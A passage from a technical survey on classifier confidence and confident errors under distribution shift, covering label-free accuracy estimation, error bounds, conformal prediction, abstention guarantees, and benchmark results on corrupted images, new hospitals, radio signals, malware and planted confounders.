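Mean confidence is 0.70 × 96.4% + 0.30 × 75% = 90% in training and 0.30 × 96.4% + 0.70 × 75% = 81.4% after the flip. Accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. Each kind of input keeps the same score, so the small drop in confidence comes entirely from conflicts becoming more common.

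At a threshold of 0.90, the model's answer is accepted only when the features agree. The flip raises the confident-error rate from 2.5% to 22.5% and the accepted-error rate from 3.6% to 75%. But the unflagged share of errors and the false-alarm rate both stay at 25%. An error goes unflagged when the stable feature is also wrong, and a right answer is flagged when only the stable feature is wrong. Each happens 25% of the time, whatever the shortcut does. The AUROC also stays at 0.75, so an evaluator who checked only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones would miss the rise in the error rate from 10% to 90%.

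### Estimating accuracy without labels

After the flip, an operator may have the second model's inputs and scores but not the correct answers. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from the scores.

The simplest method uses the model's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy. In the second example it gives 81.4%, when the true accuracy is 10%. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that if the model is calibrated on the new data, this estimate is unbiased and approaches the true accuracy as the number of cases grows. They also derive a confidence interval by treating each answer as a coin toss with its own chance of being right. For 1,000 cases after the flip, that interval would run from about 79% to 84%. It accounts for chance variation but not for a change in how confidence relates to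 accuracy. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, extends the method to other measures, such as the share of true cases that a model finds, under the same assumption.

Neural networks are often overconfident even before a shift. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) therefore estimates accuracy on the new data using the difference of confidences, which subtracts the fall in average confidence between the old data and the new from the accuracy on labelled data from the original population. For the second example this gives 90% − (90% − 81.4%) = 81.4% again, because the model was calibrated before the shift.

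In another version, Guillory and colleagues fit a line on labeled artificial shifts to predict the loss of accuracy from the loss of confidence. This cut the prediction error on natural shifts by nearly half. But the slope of the line depends on the shifts used to fit it. If only the mix of inputs changed, the second model would lose one point of accuracy for each point of confidence it lost, whereas in the flip it loses more than nine.

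*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC uses labelled source data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of answers below it equals the error rate. The share of new answers below that threshold is the estimated error rate on the new data. The second model gets 10% of training cases wrong, so 10% of its scores should fall below the threshold. Because the model gives only two scores, the conflicts have to be split at random, with a third of them counted as below the threshold. After the flip, conflicts make up 70% of cases, so about 23% of all cases count as below the threshold, and the estimated accuracy is 77%.

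The methods work much better on many shifts in real images. Garg and colleagues recalibrated the scores on the source data, then compared estimated and true accuracy on natural shifts of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The mean error was 6.0 percentage points for average confidence, 5.8 for the difference of confidences and 0.8 for ATC. The errors were far larger when the new photographs showed unfamiliar kinds of object within each class, reaching 29.9, 29.3 and 18.3 points respectively on the hardest such dataset.

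### Why every estimate needs an assumption

The operator of the second model can see that something has changed, because the features now conflict in 70% of cases instead of 30%. But at least three different changes would produce exactly these inputs.

| What changed | True accuracy |
|---|---|
| The shortcut's match with the label fell from 90% to 10% | 10% |
| Only the mix of inputs changed | 81.4% |
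| The stable feature's match with the label fell from 75% to 25% | 90% |

Any method that uses only the model, its training data and the new inputs must give the same estimate in all three cases, so it must be wrong in at least two. More unlabelled data would only estimate the 70% more precisely. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, for an arbitrary classifier, labelled source data and unlabelled new data determine the accuracy on the new data if and only if assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation between input and label.

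According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), performance estimation methods commonly assume that this relation has not changed. That makes the shift a covariate shift, the middle row of the table, where average confidence is exactly right. Unlabelled data can't refute the assumption as long as every kind of new input also occurred in training, because any mix of those inputs is compatible with it.

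One could instead assume that only the frequency of each label has changed, and that the inputs for each label look the same as before. Here the operator could rule that out, because the features would then still agree in 70% of cases. In other problems, both assumptions fit the same inputs but imply different accuracies. Garg and colleagues give an example with two overlapping bell curves, where a method that is right under one assumption is always wrong under the other.

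They also prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in a toy problem where a shortcut changes strength. This is compatible with the second example because, unlike in that example, the stable feature always determines the label. The relation between the full input and the label therefore never changes, and flipping the shortcut is a covariate shift. The classifier still relies partly on the shortcut, so it makes mistakes, but only when the two features conflict. It gets the same fraction of these cases wrong before and after the shift, so ATC only has to count the conflicts.

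In the second example, the stable feature is right only 75% of the time. The model's accuracy on conflicts falls from 75% to 3.6%, and counting them no longer helps. Even in the toy problem, ATC can overestimate accuracy if the stable feature's range shrinks.

### Error bounds and disagreement between models

An operator may be content with an upper limit on the error. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, sets out a standard one:

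test error ≤ training error + λ + discrepancy

The discrepancy and the joint error λ both depend on a chosen family of prediction rules. The discrepancy is the largest increase, from training inputs to test inputs, in how often the model disagrees with any one rule in the family. Estimating it requires no labels. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of training error and test error that a single rule in the family can achieve, and estimating it generally requires test labels.

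In the second example, the training error is 10%. The discrepancy is 40 points, because the model disagrees with the rule "follow the stable feature" in 30% of training cases and 70% of test cases. That rule has the smallest joint error, so λ is 25% + 25% = 50%. The three terms add up to a bound of 100%, and the true error is 90%. If the stable feature had flipped instead, λ would be 20%, from the shortcut's 10% error in each population, and the bound would be 70%. The two terms that the operator can compute, the training error and the discrepancy, add up to 50% in both cases. Stavropoulos uses a stricter training goal to remove the training error from the bound, but λ remains. Earlier work had shown that λ is unavoidable in the worst case.

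Other methods estimate error from disagreement between models. One trains two models on the same data with different random settings and uses their rate of disagreement as the estimated error. In the second example, both models would learn the shortcut, so they would never disagree and the estimated error would be zero.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second model, the critic, to match the original classifier on the source data and disagree with it as often as possible on the new data. Their bound on the classifier's error on the new data is its source error plus the increase in disagreement between the two datasets, with an allowance for sample size. If no simple critic can disagree with the classifier much more often on the new inputs, the true labels probably don't either. The bound assumes that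 the classifier's error rises by no more than its disagreement with the critic.

When the critic used the classifier's raw output scores, the bound held on 99% of the shifts in the image tests. Average confidence avoided underestimating the error on only 10% of shifts, the difference of confidences on 17%, and ATC on 29%. However, the bound's estimates were looser, at 15 points from the true error on average, compared with 7 for ATC. For classifiers trained to make old and new data look alike internally, the bound held on only 75% of shifts, because such training also hides the differences that the critic uses.

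Rosenfeld and Garg assume that one labelling function applies to both populations, and a flipped shortcut breaks this assumption. In the first example, the inputs are identical in both populations, so no critic can disagree with the model more in one than in the other. The bound is therefore 10%, but the true error is 90%. In the second example, the best critic follows the stable feature, which gives a bound of 10% + 40% = 50%, but the true error is again 90%.

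### What a few labels from the new population buy

Ten randomly chosen labelled cases would be enough to tell which change has occurred for the second model. The chance that it gets at least seven wrong is about 99% if the shortcut has flipped, but less than one in 1,000 if only the mix of inputs has changed.

The overall error rate doesn't show which answers to trust. Conformal prediction is one way to use labels for this. It gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and a set with several answers warns that the model's top answer may be wrong. The evaluator scores how badly each labelled case fits the model's probabilities, then sets a cut-off so that the set contains the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. This guarantee holds for any model, provided the labelled cases come from the population in which the model will be used.

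This guarantee can be useless when the model is bad. In 22.5% of cases after the flip, the second model gives the right label a probability of only 3.6%. To include the right label 90% of the time, the set would have to contain both "yes" and "no" in every case, so it would flag every answer.

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses some of the new labels to train an audit model, which predicts whether the original model is right on a given input, and the rest to set the cut-off. With enough labels from after the flip, an audit model would learn that the second model is right in 25% of agreements and 3.6% of conflicts. For a yes-or-no question, the opposite answer would therefore be right in 75% of agreements and 96.4% of conflicts. Reversing every answer would bring accuracy back to 90%.

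The paper's experiments tested the method on less extreme tasks. One applied a tumour classifier from one hospital to a population in which 10% of the images came from another. With 200 to 2,000 labels, all the methods reached the 90% target on average. Standard conformal prediction fell well short of the target on images where the classifier was unreliable, whereas the audit raised the rate on those images without making the prediction sets much larger. Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation is the quality of the audit model, because it is hard to train a good one on very few labels, some of which must be used to set the cut-off.

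Reaching the target for every class requires more labels. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, construct two populations with identical unlabelled data that require different cut-offs for the same class. A rule that uses no labels can meet the target in both only by giving unnecessarily large sets in one. Their procedure uses labelled cases, and for ten classes, a 90% target and 95% confidence that every class meets it, the formula requires at least 57 labels per class. If a class has fewer, the procedure has to include it in every set. Halving the tolerated error in the cut-offs requires about four times as many labels.

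### Guarantees for systems that can abstain

Some theorems guarantee few confident errors on almost any new inputs, without labels from the new population, if the system may abstain. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, consider a learner with labelled training examples and unlabelled test examples, which may come from an entirely different distribution. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

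1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Search the same family of rules for one that agrees with the classifier on nearly all training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs still accepted.
3. Reject every input on which the two differ, and repeat until the search finds no such rule.

The method works because the true labelling rule agrees with the classifier on the training inputs. If the classifier still made many errors on accepted test inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the search would continue. The unlabelled test inputs are essential because, without them, an adversary could find a single error and repeat it throughout the test set, and the learner could not detect the repetition.

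The guarantee limits the rejection rate on training-like inputs plus the confident-error rate on test inputs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this sum is at most √(d/n), where n is the number of examples of each kind and d measures the flexibility of the family of rules. The rejection rate on test inputs has no fixed limit, because a system should reject nearly everything if all the inputs are unfamiliar. But it can exceed the rejection rate on training inputs by at most the statistical distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In one experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained on lower-case handwritten letters and tested on a mixture of lower and upper case. A simple version of their approach rejected mostly capitals and was accurate on the rest.

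Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, instead give each abstention a fixed cost α and each error a cost of 1. Their algorithm considers every rule that fits the training labels perfectly and abstains in the way that minimises the worst possible loss among them. They prove that

expected loss ≤ α × statistical distance + (2d × log₂ 3n) ÷ n

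If the penalty for an abstention is a tenth of the penalty for an error and the distance is 0.3, the first term is 0.03. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the second term is below 0.004. The learner's loss is only slightly higher than it would be if it were given in advance the regions where the two distributions differ.

Both theorems require the labelling rule to stay fixed. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of software that detects illegal images, where a change in the law could change the rule.

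A flipped shortcut violates this requirement. In the first example, the statistical distance is zero, so the formula would give almost no loss, yet 90% of the answers are wrong. In the second example, every combination of features was common in training. Any rule that gave the same answers as the model on nearly all training inputs would also do so on the test inputs, so Rejectron would not reject any of them.

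Goldwasser and colleagues also consider a looser case, in which some rule has an error of at most η in both populations. They show that no method can then guarantee that errors and rejections add up to less than the order of √η. In the second example, the best such rule uses the stable feature and has η = 0.25, so √η is 0.5.

A system can also refuse a whole population instead of single inputs. In the framework that Stavropoulos studies, the learner either rejects the shift or accepts it with a guarantee on the test error, and it must accept if the inputs have not changed. It would therefore have to accept the first example. The theorem still holds, because the guarantee includes λ, which is 100% in that example, so the guarantee permits any error rate.

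### Calibration across several domains

Several training populations might show which features are stable even if one can't. Suppose a classifier gives a group of patients a 90% chance of illness, but 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* that such a gap suggests the classifier relies on a spurious correlation, meaning one that varies between places. Pooling the data would hide the gap, because the two rates average 90%.

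The same check would have exposed the shortcut in the second example if the training data had come from two hospitals where the shortcut matched the label at different rates. A model that used only the stable feature would have 75% confidence and 75% accuracy at both hospitals. It would be less accurate in training than the 90% model, but the flip would not affect it.

Wald and colleagues prove a theorem for a simplified setting in which the features follow a bell curve for each label. The stable features have the same distribution in every domain, while the averages and spreads of the spurious features vary. The classifier adds up the features with fixed weights and converts the total into a probability. If it is perfectly calibrated in more than 2d domains, where d is the number of spurious features, it must give every spurious feature a weight of zero. With five spurious features, for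 example, the theorem requires at least 11 domains. The classifier is then calibrated in all other domains of this kind, including ones where the correlation between the spurious features and the label reverses.

The case of one spurious feature shows where the number comes from. Let w be its weight. In domain i, let mᵢ be the gap between its averages for the two labels and sᵢ its variance. The stable features together contribute a gap a and a variance v to the total, the same everywhere. The log-odds of the label then rise with the total at a rate of

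(a + w × mᵢ) ÷ (v + w² × sᵢ)

The classifier converts totals into probabilities in the same way everywhere, so it can be calibrated in every domain only if this rate is the same in all of them. If w is not zero, the points (sᵢ, mᵢ) must lie on a straight line. Two points generally do, so a classifier that uses the shortcut can be calibrated in two domains. With three points that are not on a line, calibration in all three domains requires w = 0. The theorem's condition that the domains be in "general position" rules out points that line up by coincidence, which has probability zero if the domains vary freely. Hospitals that share habits don't vary freely, and ten with the same practice for chest tubes would provide no more information about the tube than one.

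A classifier can be calibrated in every domain and still give every case the same score, like the constant system described earlier. Wald and colleagues therefore require accuracy as well as calibration. The theorem also assumes exact calibration, which real data can only approximate.

Two further causal assumptions are that the domain does not affect the label directly, as it would if two hospitals diagnosed the same patient differently, and that there are no hidden variables. If there is a hidden confounder, a larger sample can increase confidence in a wrong estimate.

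## Tests on corrupted, relocated and later data

The theorems rest on assumptions that an operator can rarely check, so most evidence about confident errors comes from running a system on changed data whose correct answers the evaluator already has. Evaluators usually corrupt the test inputs by known amounts, collect data from a new place, or train on older data and test on newer data.

### What each design holds fixed

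In a graded corruption test, the evaluator adds increasing amounts of blur, noise or artificial cloud to ordinary test images. The cases, labels and model stay the same, so any extra errors come from the damage. But the damage doesn't change the correlations in the data. For example, blurring a set of chest X-rays doesn't change which patients have a tube. Heavy damage can also destroy the evidence for the label. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a test of models for satellite images, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) therefore call their corruptions covariate shift only to the extent that the label remains recoverable.

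Testing on data from a new place keeps the model and the possible labels fixed while introducing real differences, but they all occur together. A second hospital may have different scanners, sicker patients, different practices for inserting tubes and different doctors labelling the images. If confident errors rise, the evaluator can't tell which difference is responsible.

A time-ordered test trains only on data that existed before a certain date, which keeps future information out of the model. The later data can differ from the training data in the mix of cases, in the relation between input and right answer, or in both. In *AURORA*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) attribute drift in malware detection to adapting attackers, ordinary changes in legitimate software and imprecise features. They use "distribution shift" and "concept shift" interchangeably because their data don't separate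 the two.

None of these designs isolates a causal change. To do that, an evaluator would have to alter one relation, such as the rule doctors use to decide whether to insert a tube, and keep everything else the same. A pure concept shift leaves confidence unchanged, but a new hospital usually has a new scanner as well. Confidence may then fall because the images look different, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that it also falls when only the correlations change.

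### Corrupted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large comparison of confidence methods on corrupted data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained networks on two photograph collections, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes), and tested them on 80 corrupted versions of the test images (16 kinds of corruption at five intensities). Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption intensified.

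Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method, divides a model's raw scores by a single number chosen on undamaged images. It kept the calibration error low under mild corruption, but the error rose sharply at higher intensities. Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several networks trained separately from different random starting points, did best under strong corruption. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks, though five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not give the same benefit.

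They also rotated and shifted handwritten digits. A Bayesian method that learns a range of plausible values for each network weight was confidently wrong on these images much less often than the other methods were. It had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set, so an evaluator who looked only at that accuracy would have rejected it.

Recalibration also lowers the confidence of right answers along with wrong ones. In a two-label system, a temperature of 2 turns a confidence of 97% into 85%, so a frozen threshold of 0.90 would now flag every answer that used to score 97%, right or wrong. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study the gap between a real system and one that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. They find that rescaling hardly narrows this gap, because only new information about each input can reorder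 the answers. In their analysis, distribution shift widens the gap separately from poor ranking, noisy labels or an overly simple model.

Lehmann and colleagues ran a similar test on geospatial foundation models, which are large image models pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures for others to adapt. They compared 16 image encoders, eight of them geospatial. They kept each encoder frozen, trained a simple classifier on top of it using clean images, and then added cloud, sensor noise or motion blur in five grades. Average accuracy on four classification datasets was 84% on clean images, 34% under grade-3 cloud and 15% under grade-5 cloud, which covers the whole picture. Almost every model became overconfident. Choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clean images would not have prevented this, because the encoders' calibration rankings on clean images and under grade-3 cloud were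 almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07).

On average, 9.9% of test images met three conditions: the answer was wrong, its confidence was above 0.9, and the corruption had moved the encoder's internal representation of the image by more than the median amount. The share was 14% for the geospatial encoders and 6% for those pretrained on everyday photographs. These figures are lower bounds on the confident-error rate at a threshold of 0.9, which would also include confident errors on images whose representation moved less.

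Lehmann and colleagues suggest that geospatial pretraining makes an encoder insensitive to damage. The classifier on top receives nearly the same numbers and stays confident, although the encoder has lost just as much useful information. Their evidence is a correlation across a small set of encoders that also differ in size and architecture. One geospatial encoder, Panopticon, doesn't fit the pattern: it has stable representations but only 3% of these errors.

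The study also measured how much accuracy improves when a system rejects its least confident 10% of answers. The average gain shrank towards zero as the corruption grew, and became slightly negative for four of the 16 encoders. Part of this decline occurs because the largest possible gain falls with accuracy. If every rejected answer were wrong, accuracy would rise by about 9 points from 84%, 4 points from 34%, and less than 2 points from 15%. A gain near zero under the heaviest cloud is therefore weak evidence that confidence no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

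The excess AURC is easier to interpret. It is the AURC minus the lowest value possible at the same accuracy, so a perfect ranking scores zero.

| | Clean images | Grade-3 cloud | Grade-5 cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Excess AURC | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.201 |
| Excess AURC of a random ranking at that accuracy | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The last row is calculated as −a × ln(a), where a is the accuracy. It is approximate because the accuracies are averages over many models. On clean images, the confidence scores had about a quarter of the excess of a random ranking. They had half under grade-3 cloud and about 70% under grade-5 cloud. Confidence still gave some information about errors under cloud, but much less than on clean images.

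Standard remedies did little to improve calibration. Temperature scaling left the calibration error of the geospatial encoders under grade-3 cloud almost unchanged, at 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without. A Gaussian process, a classifier with built-in uncertainty, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Ensembles helped only partly, and for one encoder they made calibration worse at grade 5. This need not contradict the earlier success of ensembles, because Ovadia and colleagues trained whole networks separately, whereas Lehmann and colleagues trained five classifiers on one frozen encoder. If that encoder represents a cloudy field wrongly, all five classifiers receive the same faulty input.

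### New hospitals, clinics and radio conditions

FD-Shifts, a benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, combines corrupted images with new places and new classes. One of its datasets contains tissue images from several hospitals. The simplest confidence score is softmax confidence, the highest class probability. With this score, a convolutional network (a common type of image classifier) had an AURC of 1.0% on familiar hospitals and 14.3% on a new one. For a vision transformer (a newer type of network) pretrained on ImageNet, the AURC rose from 0.01% to 6.3%.

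Good performance at the familiar hospitals did not guarantee good performance elsewhere. DeepGamblers, which trains the network to abstain when it is uncertain, had an AURC of 0.4% at the familiar hospitals, less than half that of softmax confidence. At the new hospital, its AURC was 21.8%. Results on this dataset varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs of the convolutional network.

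Bungert and colleagues extended the benchmark to four biomedical tasks. The table shows the AURC, in percent, of the best method overall, which averages softmax confidence over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off.

| Task | No shift | Corrupted images | New site or batch | New variants of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 14.9 | 17.9 | 22.1 | not tested |
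| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 12.6 | 56.5 | 31.8 | not tested |
| Lung nodules | 5.8 | 7.1 | not tested | 11.5 |

For skin lesions, data from new clinics barely changed the average accepted-error rate, but lesion types missing from the training data raised it from 0.5% to 49.3%. Although the possible labels were still "benign" and "malignant", the new benign lesions had the rough skin and irregular shapes typical of malignant ones in training.

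The averages also combine opposite results from the same kind of shift. One learned confidence score was the best at a New York cancer centre but did poorly at a Barcelona hospital. Averaging over repeated runs improved results on brightened chest X-rays and worsened them on darkened ones. A successful test at one new site is therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform at another.

In radio, moving the equipment can cause even more confident errors. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustAgent-RFF*, studied systems that identify a transmitter by the tiny distortions its hardware adds to the signal. When the devices stayed the same but the distance, day or surroundings changed, accuracy fell by an average of 38.7 percentage points across five datasets and six classifiers.

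In the new conditions, 39.6% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. This accepted-error rate is the simple average of five very different rates. The researchers then applied a filter with four checks: whether the answer stays the same after small changes to the signal, whether the signal resembles the predicted device's earlier signals, whether the recording conditions look familiar, and whether the signal quality is normal. A language model selects which check to run next, but the decision comes from a fixed formula that uses only data from the original conditions.

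| Dataset | What changed | Wrong before filter | Wrong after filter | Confident answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetSTAR | Day | 3.0% | 2.6% | 98.1% |
| Bluetooth | Location | 13.7% | 3.7% | 20.3% |
| WiSig | Day | 45.4% | 22.2% | 28.4% |
| LoRa | Day | 51.9% | 50.4% | 99.3% |
| ORACLE | Distance | 83.9% | 83.2% | 51.4% |
| Average | | 39.6% | 32.4% | 59.5% |

The average improvement, from 39.6% to 32.4%, describes none of the five datasets well. On WiSig, the figures imply that the filter removed 86% of the confident errors and 60% of the confident right answers. On Bluetooth it removed 95% of the errors and 77% of the right answers. On ORACLE it removed 49% and 46%, which is little better than discarding half of the answers at random. On LoRa it kept almost all the confident answers, although more than half of them were wrong. The weak result on ORACLE may be due to the classifier,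 because a separate comparison of all six classifiers found the largest gains on that dataset.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the check for small changes. A shifted signal can lie deep inside the region that the classifier assigns to the wrong device, so small changes don't alter the answer and the error looks stable.

### Malware over time

Malware detectors have to work on software that did not exist when they were trained, and analysts can label only a fraction of it. Herzog and colleagues cite an estimate that an average organisation can label about 80 samples a day by hand, while the scanning service VirusTotal receives more than a million new files a day. Many detectors therefore withhold their least certain answers and send uncertain samples to analysts, whose labels go into the next round of training. Overconfidence also harms this training, because analysts never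 see the cases the detector could learn the most from.

Herzog and colleagues tested Android malware detectors month by month on three datasets with increasing drift. In one experiment, each detector received 50 new labels and had a target of 400 rejected apps each month. For some detectors, rejection did not improve the F1 score, which combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct.

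That result should concern operators, but it does not prove that confidence failed to identify errors. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 apps, finds 80 of the 100 malicious ones and raises 20 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.80. It then withholds 50 answers, of which 40 are correct detections, five are missed malware and five are false alarms. The error rate among accepted answers falls from 4.0% to 3.2% because errors were more common among the withheld answers. But F1 on the accepted answers falls to 0.73 because the detector withheld half of the malware it had found.

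Monthly retraining also changes the model during the test. A detector may stay accurate because it sent the right samples to analysts, or because its training works well even with poorly chosen samples. Herzog and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating good accuracy as proof that the selection works. They propose testing the confidence ranking directly with risk-coverage curves and measuring how much the error and rejection rates vary from month to month.

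### Can distance from familiar data catch more errors?

Softmax confidence missed many errors in these tests, but the main result of FD-Shifts was that no proposed replacement beat it across a realistic range of shifts. Softmax confidence, either plain or averaged over repeated runs, was the best or close to the best on every unshifted test set and every shift except new classes. Bungert and colleagues reached the same conclusion for medical images.

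The comparison somewhat favors softmax, because it counts whichever of the two versions did better. With the vision transformer at the new hospital, the plain version had an AURC of 6.3% and the averaged version 30.4%. Other studies may have underrated softmax, because computers can round very high confidences to exactly 100%, which erases the order among them. A new method could then appear to beat softmax only because of rounding. With standard 32-bit numbers, this rounding affected 82% of the vision transformer's answers on CIFAR-10 and lowered the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86.

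Many of the proposed replacements measure how far the network's internal features for an input lie from those for the training data. In FD-Shifts, such distances helped mainly when the input belonged to none of the known classes. At the new hospital, the Mahalanobis distance, which is one of these measures, had a worse AURC than plain softmax on the same type of network (9.5% versus 6.3%).

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report more success with a detector called CANARY, which adds a distance to softmax confidence instead of replacing it. It works as follows:

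1. Take the features that the network computes just before its final layer, and remove the 512 directions in which they vary most. These directions mainly separate the classes, so softmax confidence already reflects them.
2. Measure how far the remainder lies from correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert the distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, and combine them with a weight chosen on clean validation images.

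They tested five networks on 77 shifted versions of ImageNet, which makes 385 comparisons. CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence on excess AURC in 382 of them, but the differences were small. For EfficientNet-B4, a network on which softmax confidence was weak, the AUGRC fell from 15.5% to 15.3%, or about two fewer confident errors per 1,000 cases on average over all levels of coverage. For a vision transformer it fell from 9.82% to 9.80%, about two fewer per 10,000. The 385 comparisons are also not independent, since 75 of the 77 shifts are corruptions of the same validation images. Softmax confidence gets 70% to 95% of the weight in CANARY's combined score, which keeps that score close to the baseline.

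CANARY's success conflicts with FD-Shifts less than it first appears to. FD-Shifts tested distances as replacements for softmax confidence, and in that role they also did badly in Shin and Kim's experiments. On the vision transformer, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.49 for a nearest-neighbour distance and 0.42 for the Mahalanobis distance, which is worse than chance.

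Gogulapati's result is harder to reconcile, because he also combined a distance with softmax confidence. His third signal was the distance from an image's features to the average of its predicted class, and adding it lowered his AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88. Most of the harm was among the most confident answers. With the distance included, 34 of the top 5,000 answers were wrong, compared with 8 without it. At 90% coverage, the numbers of wrong answers were almost equal, at 286 and 282. He used one training run and no shifted data.

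Redundancy is one possible explanation, since Gogulapati kept all the feature directions, including those that separate the classes. Shin and Kim found that comparing an image with its predicted class, instead of with all classes together, improved AUROC by 5.6 points when the distance was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with softmax. However, Gogulapati's ranking got worse, and a purely redundant signal should have left it unchanged.

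The way Gogulapati combined the signals could explain the harm. He used logistic regression, which is fitted to predict the probability of an error rather than to rank examples well. Most of his classifier's confidences were close to 100%, so a little noise from the distance could reorder them. CANARY's percentiles spread out such crowded scores, and its weight is chosen to give the best ranking. Gogulapati suggests a similar mechanism, and also the weakness of his simple distance, as explanations, but tested neither.

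Even a better combination might not have helped him much, because his softmax confidence was already good, and Shin and Kim found that CANARY helps less in that case. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs similar to his, CANARY raised the average AUROC by less than half a point for two convolutional networks, the type he used. Testing both distances with both ways of combining them, on the same network and on clean and shifted images, would show which difference matters most.

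CANARY cannot detect a shifted input that looks typical of the wrong class. Bungert and colleagues found such cases in skin images from a new clinic, where some malignant lesions were small, bright and round, like the benign ones in training. An X-ray that shows fluid but no tube could cause the same problem.

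## Tests that plant a confounder in a predictor's training data

Tests at a new hospital can't show which of its many differences from the training data caused any extra confident errors. Planting a misleading pattern in the training data avoids this problem because the evaluator can weaken or reverse that pattern in the test data while changing little else.

### Three ways to plant a pattern

One way to plant a confounder is to add a mark to the inputs. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, marked 40,000 celebrity portraits with a copyright tag of varying opacity, a small change in brightness or a small change in tint. They trained classifiers to recognise blond hair on 16,000 portraits in which the mark matched the hair colour at a chosen rate. The classifiers were almost perfect on data with the same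 pattern. On test portraits where mark and hair colour were unrelated, accuracy fell as the match rate in training rose, down to the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier trained on the full set of portraits reached 91%, so the task itself was not the main difficulty.

A second way is to select cases so that an existing attribute tracks the label, as Jones and colleagues did with support devices in chest X-rays. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, did the same with gender and hair colour. One gender made up 98% of the blond people in their training data, and the other made up 98% of the rest. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated signals.)

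The third way is to mix data from sources that differ in how common the label is. This comes closest to a confounder in the strict sense. For example, a hospital influences how its doctors write and, because hospitals treat different patients, how many of its records are positive.

### Mixing clinical notes from two institutions

In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) combined 2,528 notes on chronic pain patients at the University of Washington with 1,877 notes on intensive-care patients from the MIMIC database. The task was to decide whether a note documents drug abuse. Because 41.1% of the Washington notes did, compared with 19.8% of the MIMIC notes, a classifier could gain accuracy by recognising where a note came from.

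The researchers controlled the strength of this pattern with a ratio, α, of the positive rate at one source to the positive rate at the other. An example with two hospitals that each supply half of the notes shows how α works.

| | Positive at hospital A | Positive at hospital B | Positive overall | α (A ÷ B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40% | 20% | 30% | 2 |
| Test, no pattern | 30% | 30% | 30% | 1 |
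| Test, reversed pattern | 20% | 40% | 30% | 0.5 |

The overall positive rate stays at 30% in every row, so an operator who monitored only that figure would miss the shift. But the same confidence score can now correspond to a different accuracy. Suppose the model recognises the hospital, is calibrated in training and gives a note from A a 90% chance of being positive. In the reversed test, the odds of a positive note at A fall from 2:3 to 1:4. This multiplies the model's odds of 9:1 by 3/8, so the note's true chance of being positive is about 77%. The same calculation applies to a "no" at B with 90% confidence. At that confidence, answers that follow the old pattern are therefore wrong 23% of the time instead of 10%, while a "yes" at B is right 96% of the time.

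Swapping the two rates keeps the overall rate constant only if the sources are the same size. If A supplied 80% of the notes, the swap would lower the overall rate from 36% to 24%, and the evaluator couldn't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of having fewer positive notes. For a share s of notes from A and an overall rate P, the rates that keep P fixed are

rate at B = P ÷ (s × α + 1 − s), and rate at A = α × rate at B

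With s = 80%, P = 36% and α = 0.5, for example, the rates must be 30% at A and 60% at B.

The ratio is also a poor measure of a pattern's strength unless the overall rate is known. Positive rates of 4% and 2% give an α of 2, just like 40% and 20%, but knowing the hospital is far less useful for predicting the label at the lower rates. It is better to compare studies by the share of cases in which the shortcut gives the right label. In the table, this share is 60% in training and 40% after the reversal, a mild pattern compared with 90% in the X-ray data and 98% in the portraits. Bender and colleagues use α for this share, so a value of 0.5 means "no pattern" in their paper and "reversed" in the table above.

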